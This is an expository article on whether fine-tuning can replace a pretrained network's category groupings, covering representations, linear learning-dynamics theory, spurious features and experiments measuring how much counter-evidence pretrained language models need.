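# Whether training can override a pretrained model's inductive biases about categories

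## What a category is inside a neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights by repeated correction. Most widely used networks are trained in more than one stage. In the first, pretraining, a network learns from a large general dataset. For example, a language model learns to predict the next word of web pages and books, and an image classifier learns to label photographs. Developers then train the pretrained model further for narrower purposes. Fine-tuning uses a smaller, chosen dataset. Continued pretraining uses more raw text or images with the original objective. Post-training covers everything that turns a pretrained language model into an assistant or a reasoning model.

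A pretrained model already treats some things as similar and others as different. For example, it might group poodles with terriers and place both far from tables. These groupings are much of what makes pretraining useful, but some are wrong for a given new task. Later training may replace those groupings or may only mask them, and we need some terms to distinguish these outcomes.

### Representations, readouts and boundaries

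Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers, transforms it and passes the result on. The list that a layer produces for an input is the representation of that input at that layer. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) runs N inputs through the first l layers and stacks the results in a matrix, with one row for each input and one column for each neuron. *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations* (Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths, 2017) compares people with image classifiers including AlexNet, whose last hidden layer represents a photograph as a row of 4,096 numbers.

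The readout is the network's last layer, which turns a representation into a label or a next word. AlexNet's readout converts the 4,096 numbers in its representation into 1,000 scores, one for each category, and the category with the highest score is the label.

A list of numbers is a set of coordinates, so each input has a position in a space and a distance from every other input. The pattern of these distances is the model's similarity structure. A category boundary is the line between inputs the model treats as members of one category and inputs it treats as members of another. Inside a network, "the category animal" can therefore mean either a region where animals lie close together or the boundary that the readout draws through the space. The readout can separate animals from other inputs correctly even when the animals don't lie close together.

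### The lizard, the leaf and the dog

A simple representation might have only two numbers, the first for surface look and the second for animacy. Suppose a lizard is at (0, 1), a leaf at (1, 0) and a dog at (4, 1). Because the lizard is small, green and motionless, it is closer on the first axis to the leaf than to the dog.

A readout with the rule "animacy above 0.5 means animal" labels all three correctly, so checking only the labels would reveal no problem. But the straight-line distance from lizard to leaf is √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41, while the distance from lizard to dog is 4. If a new classifier is built on this representation from one labelled dog and one labelled leaf, and it gives each new thing the label of the nearer example, it will label the lizard a plant. The representation encodes that lizards are animate, but differences in surface look affect the distances more.

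Rescaling the axes fixes this. Dividing the first coordinate by five and multiplying the second by five moves the lizard to (0, 5), the leaf to (0.2, 0) and the dog to (0.8, 5).

| Pair | Distance before | Distance after |
|---|---|---|
| Lizard and leaf | 1.41 | 5.00 |
| Lizard and dog | 4.00 | 0.80 |
| Leaf and dog | 3.16 | 5.04 |

The same classifier, built from the same two examples, now labels the lizard an animal. The rescaling adds no information to the representation, because it is reversible. The original readout still gives the same labels as before if its threshold moves from 0.5 to 2.5.

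This compensation by the readout is quite general. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) demonstrate it for a two-layer linear network, in which a matrix W₁ turns the input x into a hidden representation W₁x and a readout W₂ turns that into the output W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves every output unchanged, because the two Qs cancel, but can change the distances in the hidden layer almost arbitrarily. (For the lizard, Q is the matrix with 1/5 and 5 on its diagonal.) Braun and his co-authors use this freedom to arrange the hidden representations of a set of items in the shape of an elephant, while the output still places each item correctly in a hierarchy. Correct labels alone therefore don't determine the similarity structure, though the training data determine it completely if the weights must also be as small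 as possible. In *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) compare this to two sorting algorithms that go through quite different steps and return the same sorted list.

In a real network, nobody knows beforehand which axes to stretch, so Peterson and colleagues estimate this from human similarity ratings. They model the similarity of two images as a weighted sum, Σ wₖfᵢₖfⱼₖ, where fᵢₖ is the k-th number in the representation of image i, and choose the weights wₖ that best reproduce the ratings. If a weight is positive, its square root is the factor by which to stretch that axis. The repair in the lizard example corresponds to weights of 1/25 and 25.

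Whether the lizard's position is wrong depends on how one measures distance. Cosine similarity, a common alternative, compares only the directions of two points from the origin. The lizard's cosine similarity is 0 to the leaf and about 0.24 to the dog, so by this measure it was closer to the dog from the start. A claim that two things are "close" in a model therefore needs a stated measure, ideally one that matches how later learning will use the representation.

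### Inductive bias and where it comes from

The rules "animacy above 0.5" and "surface look above 2.5" both fit one dog and one leaf, but they classify the lizard differently, so those two examples are not enough to define "animal". Animacy is the target feature, the property that should decide the category. Surface look is a spurious feature, which only tends to occur with the target feature in the training data.

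*Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) points out that infinitely many functions fit any finite set of training examples. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some of these functions over others. It may exclude a function outright or only make it less likely to emerge. The no-free-lunch theorem states that no learning algorithm does better than any other when averaged over every function that might have produced the data. *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020) concludes from this that generalisation requires some set of preferences. An inductive bias is therefore a fault only when it does not suit the problem.

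Part of the bias comes from the architecture, the fixed wiring of the network. A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position in an image, which favours solutions that respond to a local pattern wherever it appears. The training objective also contributes, since training a network to tell breeds apart will favour different distinctions from training it to match pictures to captions. Pretraining on unlabelled data helps only if regularities in the inputs carry information about the labels needed later. The pretraining data are another source of bias. If nearly every small, green, motionless thing in the dataset is a plant, surface appearance is an excellent cue, and training will rarely penalise a network for relying on it.

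*Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) defines inductive biases as the influences on a network's solution other than the data, and counts the network's initial weights among them. In fine-tuning, the initial weights come from pretraining, so the pretraining data become a source of bias. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to correct a category, because fine-tuning changes the weights, though normally not the architecture, and so may be able to change a preference stored in them.

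A model can represent a feature without preferring to generalise by it, as Warstadt and colleagues stress. The lizard's representation contains animacy, but the classifier built on it generalises by surface appearance. To measure the preference directly, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, treat the whole pretrained model as a learner. In the simplest version of their procedure, the researcher specifies a grouping to test, such as animals against plants, and creates many small datasets in which all members of a group share a label, 0 or 1, drawn at random for each group. The researcher then adapts the model to each dataset separately and records its predictions for inputs left out of the training. If the model's bias follows the grouping, its predictions for a lizard and a dog will agree within each dataset, while its predictions for a lizard and a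 leaf will often differ. Vafa and his co-authors score agreement within groups and difference between groups separately, because a model that gave every input the same label would have perfect agreement without distinguishing the groups.

### When a category is mistaken

The way a network groups points into categories is wrong only relative to a stated standard, and people use several. One is biological fact, such as that lizards are animals. Another is human judgement, which researchers can measure by having people rate pairs of images for similarity. A third is the system's purpose. Grouping a lizard with leaves is an error if the system counts wildlife, but it may be what a researcher studying camouflage wants.

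These standards can disagree. Botanists class the tomato as a fruit, while cooks treat it as a vegetable. A child may group whales with sharks, though whales are more closely related to cows. Training that moves a model closer to one standard can move it further from another, so the statement that training "fixed" a category is incomplete without a named standard.

### Four tests of an override

Overriding a pretrained grouping means replacing it. Suppose a developer fine-tunes the lizard model on photographs of lizards labeled "animal", and the error rate drops to zero. Four tests help determine how strong the override is.

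After training, the model should correctly label new photographs of the same kinds of lizard and setting it was trained on. A model that fails this test has not learned the correction. Passing is weak evidence of a broader change, because a model could pass by learning a narrow exception for lizards.

*New inputs* are out of distribution, meaning that they differ systematically from the training data. Examples are a line drawing of a lizard, a gecko on bark, or a stick insect, which poses the same problem and never appeared in the fine-tuning set. Klabunde and colleagues caution that two models may agree on a set of inputs only because those inputs are easy, and that unfamiliar inputs tend to reveal their differences. There is also good reason to test the lizard in more than one kind of task. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) hypothesise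 that conventional training often splits one concept into disconnected pieces, each serving different contexts. If so, correcting one piece could leave the others unchanged. They demonstrated this only in tiny networks that each draw a single picture, so it is a conjecture for large models.

The test of internal structure checks whether the model's representation of the lizard is now closer to that of the dog than to that of the leaf. If two models give different outputs, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the readout accounts for the whole difference, but matching outputs don't show whether the representations match. A model can pass both behavioural tests with a new readout on top of its old similarity structure.

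Researchers can check whether the correction lasts by training the model on something else, such as an unrelated task or more raw text, and then running the other tests again. If the model goes back to grouping lizards with plants, the earlier training had suppressed the old grouping without removing it.

A model can pass some of these tests and fail others, and not every use requires all four. A sorting machine that sees the same few objects under the same lighting for years may only need to pass the test on training-like inputs. A general-purpose assistant needs to pass more of them, because it meets unfamiliar cases daily and its developers keep retraining it.

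### Tools for reading internal structure

A probe is a small classifier trained to decode information from a model's representations. To build one for animacy, a researcher runs a set of inputs through the model without changing its weights, records the representation h of each at some layer, and pairs it with the correct answer. A linear probe usually has the form ŷ = g(Wh + b), where training adjusts only W and b, and g converts the resulting score into a prediction. The probe's accuracy on new inputs measures how well a linear classifier can decode the property. Researchers call the ease of decoding a feature its extractability. The method goes back to Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). High accuracy shows that the information is present, but not whether the model depends on it, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes.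 Low accuracy doesn't show that the information is absent, because it may be present in a form that a linear probe recovers poorly, according to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026). A linear probe would also miss the rescaling that caused the lizard to be classified as a plant. It can decode animacy perfectly both before and after the rescaling, because its own weights can grow or shrink to compensate.

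Comparing distance matrices can catch that fault. The technique came from neuroscience, where it is called representational similarity analysis. The researcher picks a set of items, computes the distance between the representations of every pair, and enters the results in a square table. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) gives the most common measure as one minus the correlation between the two lists of activity, though straight-line distance also works. A second table comes from another network, from the same network before training, or from people, for example through tasks in which they pick the odd one out of three. The degree of match is the correlation between corresponding entries. Two networks can be compared even if they have different numbers of neurons in no common order, because the tables only have to cover the same items. In the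 lizard example, with biology as the standard, a pair from the same kingdom gets 0 and a pair from different kingdoms gets 1. The correlation with the model's distances is about −0.75 before the rescaling and almost exactly 1 after it. The method detects the rescaling because it is sensitive to how strongly a network encodes each feature, but that sensitivity can also mislead. Muttenthaler and colleagues imagine one system that devotes 99% of its neurons to signal A and 1% to signal B, and another with the proportions reversed. Both hold the same information, and regression from one to the other finds them identical, but their distance matrices look very different. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, also show that representations that serve a task equally well can produce different matrices. A shift in the matrix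 after fine-tuning is therefore good evidence of a changed category only when the model's generalisation to new inputs shifts with it.

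## What mathematical models of learning predict

The lizard example began with a trained network that already placed a lizard near a leaf. Mathematical models of learning can show how training produces such a grouping and make definite predictions about when more training will replace it, but they drastically simplify the network.

Most of these models are deep linear networks, in which each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. Braun and his co-authors studied one with two layers. Because the product of two matrices is another matrix, two layers can't compute anything that a single layer couldn't. But the second layer changes how the network learns, since the correction to each layer depends on the current weights of the other.

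### How categories form

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, analyse a network that receives an item, such as a canary, and must output its properties, such as "can fly". Their smallest example has a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. Suppose all four grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own: the canary flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals. A table of these facts, with 1 where an item has a property and 0 where it doesn't, contains twelve ones.

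A standard operation called the singular value decomposition splits this table into modes, each of which pairs a contrast among the items with the properties that go with it. One mode covers what all four items share, another separates animals from plants, and two more separate bird from fish and tree from flower. Each mode has a strength s, and the squares of the strengths are 7, 3, 1 and 1. These add up to 12, the number of ones in the table, so the animal–plant mode accounts for three times as much of the data as the bird–fish mode.

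In an earlier paper, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, derived how fast a mode grows in a two-layer network that starts from small weights and receives uncorrelated inputs:

τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

Here u is the mode's current strength in the network, the product of the weight leading into the hidden layer and the weight leading out of it. Training time t counts passes through the data, du/dt is the rate of growth, and τ is the inverse of the learning rate. The factor (s − u) is the remaining error, so growth stops when u reaches s. The factor u appears because the correction to each weight is a multiple of the other weight, so when both are near zero, neither changes much. As a result, u follows an S-shaped curve, with a long plateau followed by a rapid rise.

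If a mode starts at a small strength ε, it comes within ε of its final value after a time of about

t = (τ/s) ln(s/ε)

With ε = 0.001, the network takes about 3.0τ to learn the mode that all four items share, 4.3τ for the animal–plant mode, and 6.9τ for the bird–fish and tree–flower modes. It learns broad distinctions first because they explain more of the data. A network with a single matrix of weights instead learns all the modes at roughly the same time, because its learning time is τ ln(s/ε), with no s dividing τ.

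The order of learning produces temporary mistakes. Until the bird–fish mode begins to grow, the canary and the salmon have practically the same hidden representation, so the network predicts the same properties for both. The final prediction for "the salmon can fly" is the sum of +¼ from the shared mode, +¼ from the animal–plant mode and −½ from the bird–fish mode, which is correctly zero. Because the negative term is learned last, the prediction in the example above climbs to about 0.38 at 2.6τ before falling back. Saxe and colleagues compare this to young children who believe that worms have bones, although nobody taught them that. More of the same training is enough to correct a mistaken grouping of this kind.

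Other mistakes are permanent, because the network learns whatever properties occur together, whether or not they make a sensible category. For a category hidden among unrelated items and properties, Saxe and his co-authors calculate a coherence

C = SNR × KₒK_f / √(NₒN_f)

where Kₒ and K_f are the numbers of items and properties in the category, and Nₒ and N_f are the numbers in the whole dataset. SNR is (p − q)²/(q(1 − q)), which compares the probability p that a member has one of the category's properties with the background probability q. If C is 1 or less, the network doesn't learn the category at all. The threshold is low. Among 1,000 items and 1,600 properties, a category of 40 items and 40 properties has a coherence of about 1.26 when SNR is 1. "Small, green, motionless things" could easily pass.

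Some of these results also appear in nonlinear networks. In 2013 Saxe and colleagues trained a nonlinear network on 32 items with a hierarchy of features, and its learning curves stayed close to the predicted ones, though they warned that the match probably depends on the problem. An older simulation of a nonlinear network, which the 2018 paper reproduces, also separated animals from plants before birds from fish. The learning curves and the order of learning also depend on the starting weights. Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, solved the equations for networks in which one layer starts with larger weights than the other. As that imbalance grows, the S-shaped curves turn into the simple exponential ones of a single-matrix network, and the broad-to-fine order disappears.

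### What fine-tuning inherits from pretraining

The equations so far describe a network that starts with almost no knowledge. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, work out what happens when training has two stages. They use an even simpler design, the diagonal linear network, in which each input feature has its own channel to the output and the channels never mix. A feature enters through a hidden weight w and leaves through a readout weight v, and the product β = wv is the feature's strength in the output. (Each channel really has two paths, one positive and one negative, which lets the network start with an output of zero without getting stuck there.)

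The researchers first train the network until it fits the pretraining task perfectly. They then reset every readout weight to a fixed value γ and equalise the hidden weights of the two paths, so that the paths cancel and the output is zero for every input. Fine-tuning therefore starts with none of the outputs learned in pretraining. Only the size of the hidden weights carries over, and it is large for features that the pretraining task used and small for the rest.

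Usually many combinations of strengths fit the fine-tuning data exactly. Anguita and his co-authors prove that training ends at the combination with the lowest total penalty. A feature that ends fine-tuning with strength z contributes

q_k(z) = (√k/4) × [1 − √(1 + 4z²/k) + (2z/√k) arcsinh(2z/√k)]

to that total. The function arcsinh is the inverse hyperbolic sine, which grows like a logarithm when its argument is large. Pretraining enters through k, which has a separate value for each feature d:

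k_d = [2c(1 + λ)(1 + √(1 + (b_d/c)²)) + γ²]²

In this formula, b_d is the strength that pretraining gave the feature, and c is the overall size of the weights before pretraining. λ runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when the hidden weights start out larger than the readout weights. A larger b_d increases k_d and reduces the penalty.

Suppose that c = 0.001, λ = 0 and γ = 0, and that pretraining gave the features it used a strength of 3.16, as in the researchers' simulations.

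| Strength after fine-tuning | Penalty if pretraining used the feature | Penalty if it did not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.020 | 1.305 |
| 1 | 0.078 | 2.955 |
| 2 | 0.307 | 6.602 |

Giving an unused feature one unit of strength is about 38 times harder than giving a used feature the same amount, because at the start of fine-tuning the hidden weights are about 0.045 for the unused feature and 1.78 for the used one.

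The penalty only chooses among solutions that fit the fine-tuning data, so counter-evidence can override its strong bias towards old groupings. Suppose that a network learned in pretraining to use surface look and ignore animacy. In every fine-tuning example, the two features have the same value, and the correct output equals that value. Any pair of strengths that adds up to 1 fits these examples. Minimising the penalty gives 0.9994 to surface look and 0.0006 to animacy, so the network learns almost nothing about animacy. If we then add an example in which surface look is 1, animacy is 0 and the correct output is 0, the only solution that fits all the examples puts 0 on surface look and 1 on animacy. Training ends there despite the higher penalty.

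One example can't be relied on to do this in practice. The theorem assumes that training continues until the error is exactly zero, and the unused channel learns slowly at first because its hidden weight is tiny. A developer who stops early may find that the model still relies on the old feature, even though the data rule it out. Still, the calculation distinguishes how strong a pretrained bias is from whether the new data are consistent with it.

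### The trade-off between old features and few features

The penalty is lower for solutions that use old features, and it may also favour sparse solutions, which use few features. The table above shows both effects. Splitting one unit of strength equally between two used features halves the penalty, from 0.078 to about 0.039, which favours spreading reliance over many of them. Splitting it between two unused features reduces the penalty by only about 12%, so there is much less reason to spread.

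Anguita and colleagues measure the preference for sparse solutions by the ℓ-order. It is 1 when the penalty grows in proportion to a feature's new strength, which favours sparse solutions, and 2 when the penalty grows with the square of that strength. They measure reliance on old features by the pretraining dependence, or PD. At PD = 0 a feature's old strength does not affect the penalty, and at PD = −1 doubling the old strength halves it. Different starting weights lead to four regimes. Training is usually called "rich" when it reshapes a network's features and "lazy" when it leaves them nearly fixed.

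| Regime | Old features cheaper? | Favours few features? | Starting weights | Worked best when the new task needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich, independent of pretraining | No | Yes | λ near −1, γ near 0 | Features the old task did not use |
| Lazy, dependent on pretraining | Yes | No | c near 0, λ near 1 | All the old features |
| Lazy, independent of pretraining | No | No | Very large c or γ | None of the three cases compared |
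| Rich, dependent on pretraining | Partly | Partly | Intermediate λ | A few of the old features |

The fourth regime is a compromise because no choice of starting weights gives the full benefit of both preferences. The researchers prove that the ℓ-order and PD add up to between 1 and 2. If PD is −1, the ℓ-order must be 2, and if the ℓ-order is 1, PD must be 0. In the worked example, one unit on a used feature has an ℓ-order of 1.98 and a PD of −0.98, which add up to 1, the lowest sum the theorem allows.

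The best regime for correcting a mistaken category depends on the cause of the mistake. If the model already represents animacy but gives more weight to surface appearance, the correction requires selecting one of its existing features, and the rich, pretraining-dependent regime should suit that. If the model didn't learn to represent animacy during pretraining, dependence on pretraining is mostly a handicap. A developer who downloads a pretrained model can set only γ, the scale of the new readout, because c and λ describe the weights before pretraining.

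### A test on photographs

Anguita and colleagues tested these predictions in a more realistic network using CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. They pretrained the image classifier ResNet-18 on 98 classes, fine-tuned it on the other two, and repeated this with fifty random splits. The network has no exact counterparts of c, λ and γ, so they used stand-ins: multiplying all the initial weights by a constant, multiplying only those in the earlier layers, and rescaling the final layer after pretraining.

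The results mostly matched the theory's predictions. Starting the earlier layers at a smaller scale than usual improved accuracy on new images after fine-tuning, and a larger overall scale reduced it. A smaller readout helped at intermediate amounts of fine-tuning data. The order of the settings for the earlier layers was not always consistent, but the researchers report that the inconsistencies were not statistically significant. The last layer's representations varied along fewer dimensions after fine-tuning than before, and nearly all the remaining dimensions were already present after pretraining, as one would expect if fine-tuning selects from old features.

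A smaller scale in the earlier layers also helped with a 60/40 split of the classes, with a different training algorithm, and when the two new classes were house numbers from another dataset. In a small transformer (the architecture behind most language models) that learned modular arithmetic, a smaller scale in the first layer generally helped too. Tasks whose moduli shared no prime factor with those from pretraining were noticeably harder.

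This is indirect evidence about overriding categories, though. The researchers did not control how many features each task needed or how far the tasks overlapped, and a ResNet has nonlinear layers and shortcuts between layers that the theory leaves out. More importantly, they gave the network new classes to learn, so there was no wrong grouping of those classes for training to override.

### When the new answer is the opposite of the old one

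Correcting a network sometimes means teaching it the reverse of what it has learned, for example when a new task swaps the labels "animal" and "plant". Psychologists call this reversal learning, and deep linear networks have a peculiar difficulty with it.

Let a be the weight that carries a mode into the hidden layer and b the weight that carries it out, so that the mode's strength is ab. Saxe and colleagues give the equations for training as

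τ da/dt = b(s − ab) and τ db/dt = a(s − ab)

Suppose the network has learned a mode of strength 1 with a = b = 1, and the target s then changes to −1. Both weights receive the same correction, so they stay equal. Their product, the mode's strength, therefore can't be negative and can't reach the new target. It shrinks from 1 towards 0, erasing what the network had learned, and stays there because both corrections are zero at a = b = 0. Meanwhile, the squared error falls from 4 to 1.

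Zero is a saddle point. The error would fall again if one weight became positive and the other negative, but weights that start exactly equal stay equal because training keeps a² − b² constant.

Any imbalance between the two weights lets the network escape the trap. If a starts slightly larger than b, the gap between them widens while both weights shrink, until b passes through zero and becomes negative. Solving the equations shows that the strength reaches −0.5, halfway from zero to the new answer, after about 5τ if the initial gap is 0.01 and about 14τ if it is one millionth. Dominé and colleagues report that rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic eventually let simulations of balanced networks escape too, but extremely slowly. When they gave the two layers different scales, reversal always succeeded.

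Large networks start from random weights and train on random batches of data, so they are unlikely to be exactly balanced. A more plausible symptom is a delay, with a period when the model gives neither answer confidently. Someone who checked only whether the old error had gone might stop training too soon.

Freezing the hidden weight a at 1 also works. The readout weight b then moves straight from 1 to −1, which is the linear version of retraining only the last layer. Most corrections to a category are not reversals. Moving the lizard from plants to animals, for example, changes the answer for one item and can leave the rest of the animal–plant distinction as it is.

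### Faults that the new data never touch

A simpler kind of failure needs only two weights to explain. Roh, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LEVI*, restate a lemma by Xue and co-authors (2023) about a model with the output

ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

where x₁ is a spurious feature and x₂ is the target feature. With squared error, each training example changes w₁ by η(y − ŷ)x₁, where y is the correct output and η is the learning rate. If x₁ is zero in every fine-tuning example, every change to w₁ is zero.

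Suppose a model outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, pretraining left w₁ = 0.8 and w₂ = 0.2, and the correct output is x₂. Fine-tuning on examples with x₁ = 0 raises w₂ to 1, which reduces the error on those examples to zero but leaves w₁ at 0.8. On a new input with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the model outputs 0.8, the same as before fine-tuning, although the correct output is 0.

The zero in the lemma is less special than it looks. If one measures each feature from its average in the fine-tuning data, a feature that never varies is zero throughout. (Without this adjustment, a constant feature with some other value could still change w₁, but only because w₁ would help to set the overall level of the output. The data would contain no information about what should happen when the feature changes.)

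Training can remove a model's reliance on a spurious feature if that feature varies in the data. Adding an example with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and y = 0 changes w₁ by −ηw₁ at every step, which shrinks it to zero. Data that merely lacks the spurious feature doesn't have this effect. If a developer who worries about backgrounds fine-tunes an animal classifier on photographs that all have the same plain backdrop, the model won't learn a new background cue, but it also won't see any examples that could correct an old one.

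A model can keep relying on cues from pretraining while also learning new ones during fine-tuning. Roh and colleagues give the example of a classifier that learned to rely on backgrounds in pretraining and is then trained on pictures in which most of the ducks are white. It may end up using both background and colour. They also fine-tuned a pretrained language model to recommend films and products and tested it under 20 shifts in the data. Under these shifts, it did worse than both the original pretrained model and one trained from scratch. This result fits their explanation, but a drop in accuracy alone doesn't show which features caused it.

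In Anguita and colleagues' theory, the network drops any feature that doesn't help to fit the new data. This doesn't contradict the lemma, because they reset the output to zero before fine-tuning, and a feature that never varies then stays at zero. Its hidden weight stays large, though, so a later task could easily bring the feature back. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all weights a little at each step, would also reduce w₁ without any counter-evidence, but it would shrink useful weights too.

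Whether a correction lasts also depends on which inputs vary in later training. Dominé and colleagues show that when a deep linear network learns one task and then another, the second can overwrite the first, whatever the starting balance between the layers. The error on the first task rises by half the squared difference between the two tasks' tables of associations. Their inputs vary in every direction, so the second task affects everything the network learned from the first. In the two-weight model, however, later data in which x₁ never varies would preserve a corrected w₁, just as they preserve a faulty one.

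### What the simplifications leave out

*Make Haste Slowly* (2025) points out that deep linear networks can represent only linear relations between inputs and outputs. They therefore cannot learn many ordinary categories, such as one whose members have exactly one of two features. As a result, these models cannot describe how a network corrects its boundary for such a category.

Diagonal networks also receive each feature ready-made in its own channel. A large network has to construct a feature such as animacy from pixels or words, using weights that also serve other features. Fine-tuning on data without the spurious feature might therefore change that feature by accident, for better or worse, which can't happen in the two-weight model. A single number for a feature's strength in pretraining also doesn't capture how easily the new task can use the feature, so researchers have to measure this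 extractability in the trained model.

The assumption of uncorrelated inputs gives each mode its own growth equation, but it fits this subject poorly because spurious features are correlated with target features. Anguita and colleagues allow features to occur together in the fine-tuning data, but their theorem describes the end of training, when error reaches zero, and developers of large models usually stop well before that.

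Only the theory's qualitative predictions are worth applying to large networks. These are that a network favours the old feature when the data leave the choice open, and that counter-evidence can settle the choice. The theory doesn't give the amount of counter-evidence that a real pretrained model needs, and the 38-to-1 penalty is specific to one choice of starting weights in a linear network.

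## Fine-tuning experiments with two competing features

To measure how much counter-evidence a real pretrained model needs, researchers build datasets in which two features compete to explain the label.

### The design

Suppose a pretrained model has to learn which sentences are grammatical. The target feature is agreement between the verb and its subject, and the spurious feature is the word "often" at the start. In the initial training set, every sentence has both features or neither, so either one predicts the label perfectly. The researcher then replaces a measured share of the sentences with counter-evidence, such as "Often the girls is playing", which starts with "often" but is ungrammatical.

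| Dose | Both features | Neither feature | "Often" only | Labels that "often" predicts correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 500 | 500 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 450 | 450 | 100 | 900 |
| 50% | 250 | 250 | 500 | 500 |

Agreement predicts all 1,000 labels at every dose. At 10%, a model that relies only on "often" still labels 90% of its training sentences correctly, so it has little error left to correct. At 50%, "often" predicts the labels no better than chance. However, the larger dose also leaves only a quarter of the sentences grammatical, so a model could reach 75% accuracy by labelling every sentence ungrammatical.

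After training, the researcher tests the model on new sentences that start with "often" and have a verb that disagrees with its subject. A model that relies on agreement will reject them, and one that relies on "often" will accept them.

A model could also fit every training sentence at every dose, and pass the test, by learning the rule "starts with 'often' and the verb agrees". Only a sentence with the target feature alone, such as "The girls are playing", can show whether the model learned this rule.

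### Measuring extractability

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) used this design in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* to investigate why BERT, a language model from 2018, relied on one feature when a better one was available. When fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another, BERT classified "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer", because the two share all their words. It did this even though 10% of the training examples with this kind of overlap were counter-evidence, and probes could recover who did what to whom from its representations with over 90% accuracy.

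The researchers suspected that the worse feature was easier to extract. A probe's final accuracy can't show this, because two probes may both reach 99% after very different amounts of training. They instead used minimum description length (MDL), the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the inputs. The sender splits the data into blocks, trains a classifier on the blocks already sent and uses it to predict the next one. Each label takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the classifier gave the correct label, so an even guess between two labels takes 1 bit and a correct prediction with p = 0.99 takes 0.0145.

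Suppose there are 2,000 labels, and the classifier guesses until it has seen enough examples to detect a feature, then predicts with p = 0.99. If it needs 100 examples to detect the spurious feature s ("often") and 1,000 to detect the target feature t (agreement), the description lengths are about 128 and 1,015 bits. The relative extractability of the target is MDL(s)/MDL(t), or about 0.13 here. A value above 1 would mean the target was easier to extract.

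Unlike the linear probes described earlier, this classifier can change every weight in the network, so the score measures how quickly a pretrained model learns a feature in isolation. Because the researchers obtained the score by fine-tuning, it is less surprising that it predicts the results of fine-tuning. But they measured each feature separately and then predicted which one the model would rely on when both were present. Treating the score as a measure of bias also avoids a claim about how much information a representation holds. *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (2021) notes that using probes to measure this information has drawn extensive criticism and produced paradoxical results.

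### From number sequences to grammar

Lovering and colleagues first trained a small recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time, to classify 200,000 artificial sequences of ten numbers. The network had no pretraining. The spurious feature was always the presence of the number 2, while the target feature varied.

| Target feature | Description length, thousands of bits | Relative extractability |
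|---|---|---|
| The number 1 occurs | 0.29 | 1.259 |
| The sequence begins with a repeated number | 175.74 | 0.002 |
| Two neighbouring numbers match | 242.20 | 0.001 |
| The first and last numbers match | 397.64 | 0.001 |

When the target was the presence of the number 1, counter-evidence in 0.1% of the data was enough to remove all errors. When the target was a match between the first and last numbers, the network kept relying on the number 2 even when counter-evidence made up a large part of the data. The longest description lengths are only rough, because two of them exceeded the 200,000 bits that guessing would have needed, after the classifiers overfitted the small early blocks. All the networks eventually classified sequences containing both features correctly, but some still misclassified sequences containing only the target, which is the error the loophole allows.

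The researchers then fine-tuned pretrained language models on 2,000 sentences at a time, with 0 to 50% counter-evidence. They built 20 datasets covering three areas of English grammar: agreement between subject and verb, words such as "ever" that need a negative context, and the gap left by words such as "what". In one agreement task, the spurious feature was a singular noun just before the verb. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" has both this feature and correct agreement. The counter-evidence replaced "wound" with "wounds", which kept the singular noun before the verb but broke the agreement.

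The researchers compared the 20 datasets by rank correlation, which is 1 when two quantities put the datasets in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. In Lovering and colleagues' summary of the work, the first measure of performance is the average F-score, which penalises both false alarms and misses. But the paper uses the smallest dose at which the F-score rose above 0.99, so a negative correlation in the paper supports the hypothesis.

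| Model | Relative extractability and average F-score | Relative extractability and smallest sufficient dose |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.79 | −0.82 |
| RoBERTa | 0.83 | −0.74 |
| T5 | 0.57 | −0.67 |
| GPT-2 | 0.73 | −0.50 |
| GloVe baseline | 0.14 | −0.58 |

The GloVe baseline is a recurrent network that starts from one fixed list of numbers for each word. It looks quite different from the pretrained models in F-score, but not in smallest dose. It is a poor comparison in any case, because it could learn the target feature on its own in only 11 of the 20 datasets.

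For RoBERTa, the extractability of the spurious feature alone predicted the necessary dose about as well as the ratio did (correlations of −0.73 and −0.74). For T5, the ratio was a much better predictor (−0.67, against −0.27 for extractability alone). The general pattern is clear enough, but 20 datasets built from three grammatical constructions can't establish a precise law.

When the target feature was easier to extract than the spurious one, the models often used it even if no training examples contradicted the spurious feature. When the target was much harder to extract, they could miss it, even though they learned it readily from data without the spurious feature. Lovering and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning may fail if pretraining has not made the necessary feature easy enough to extract.

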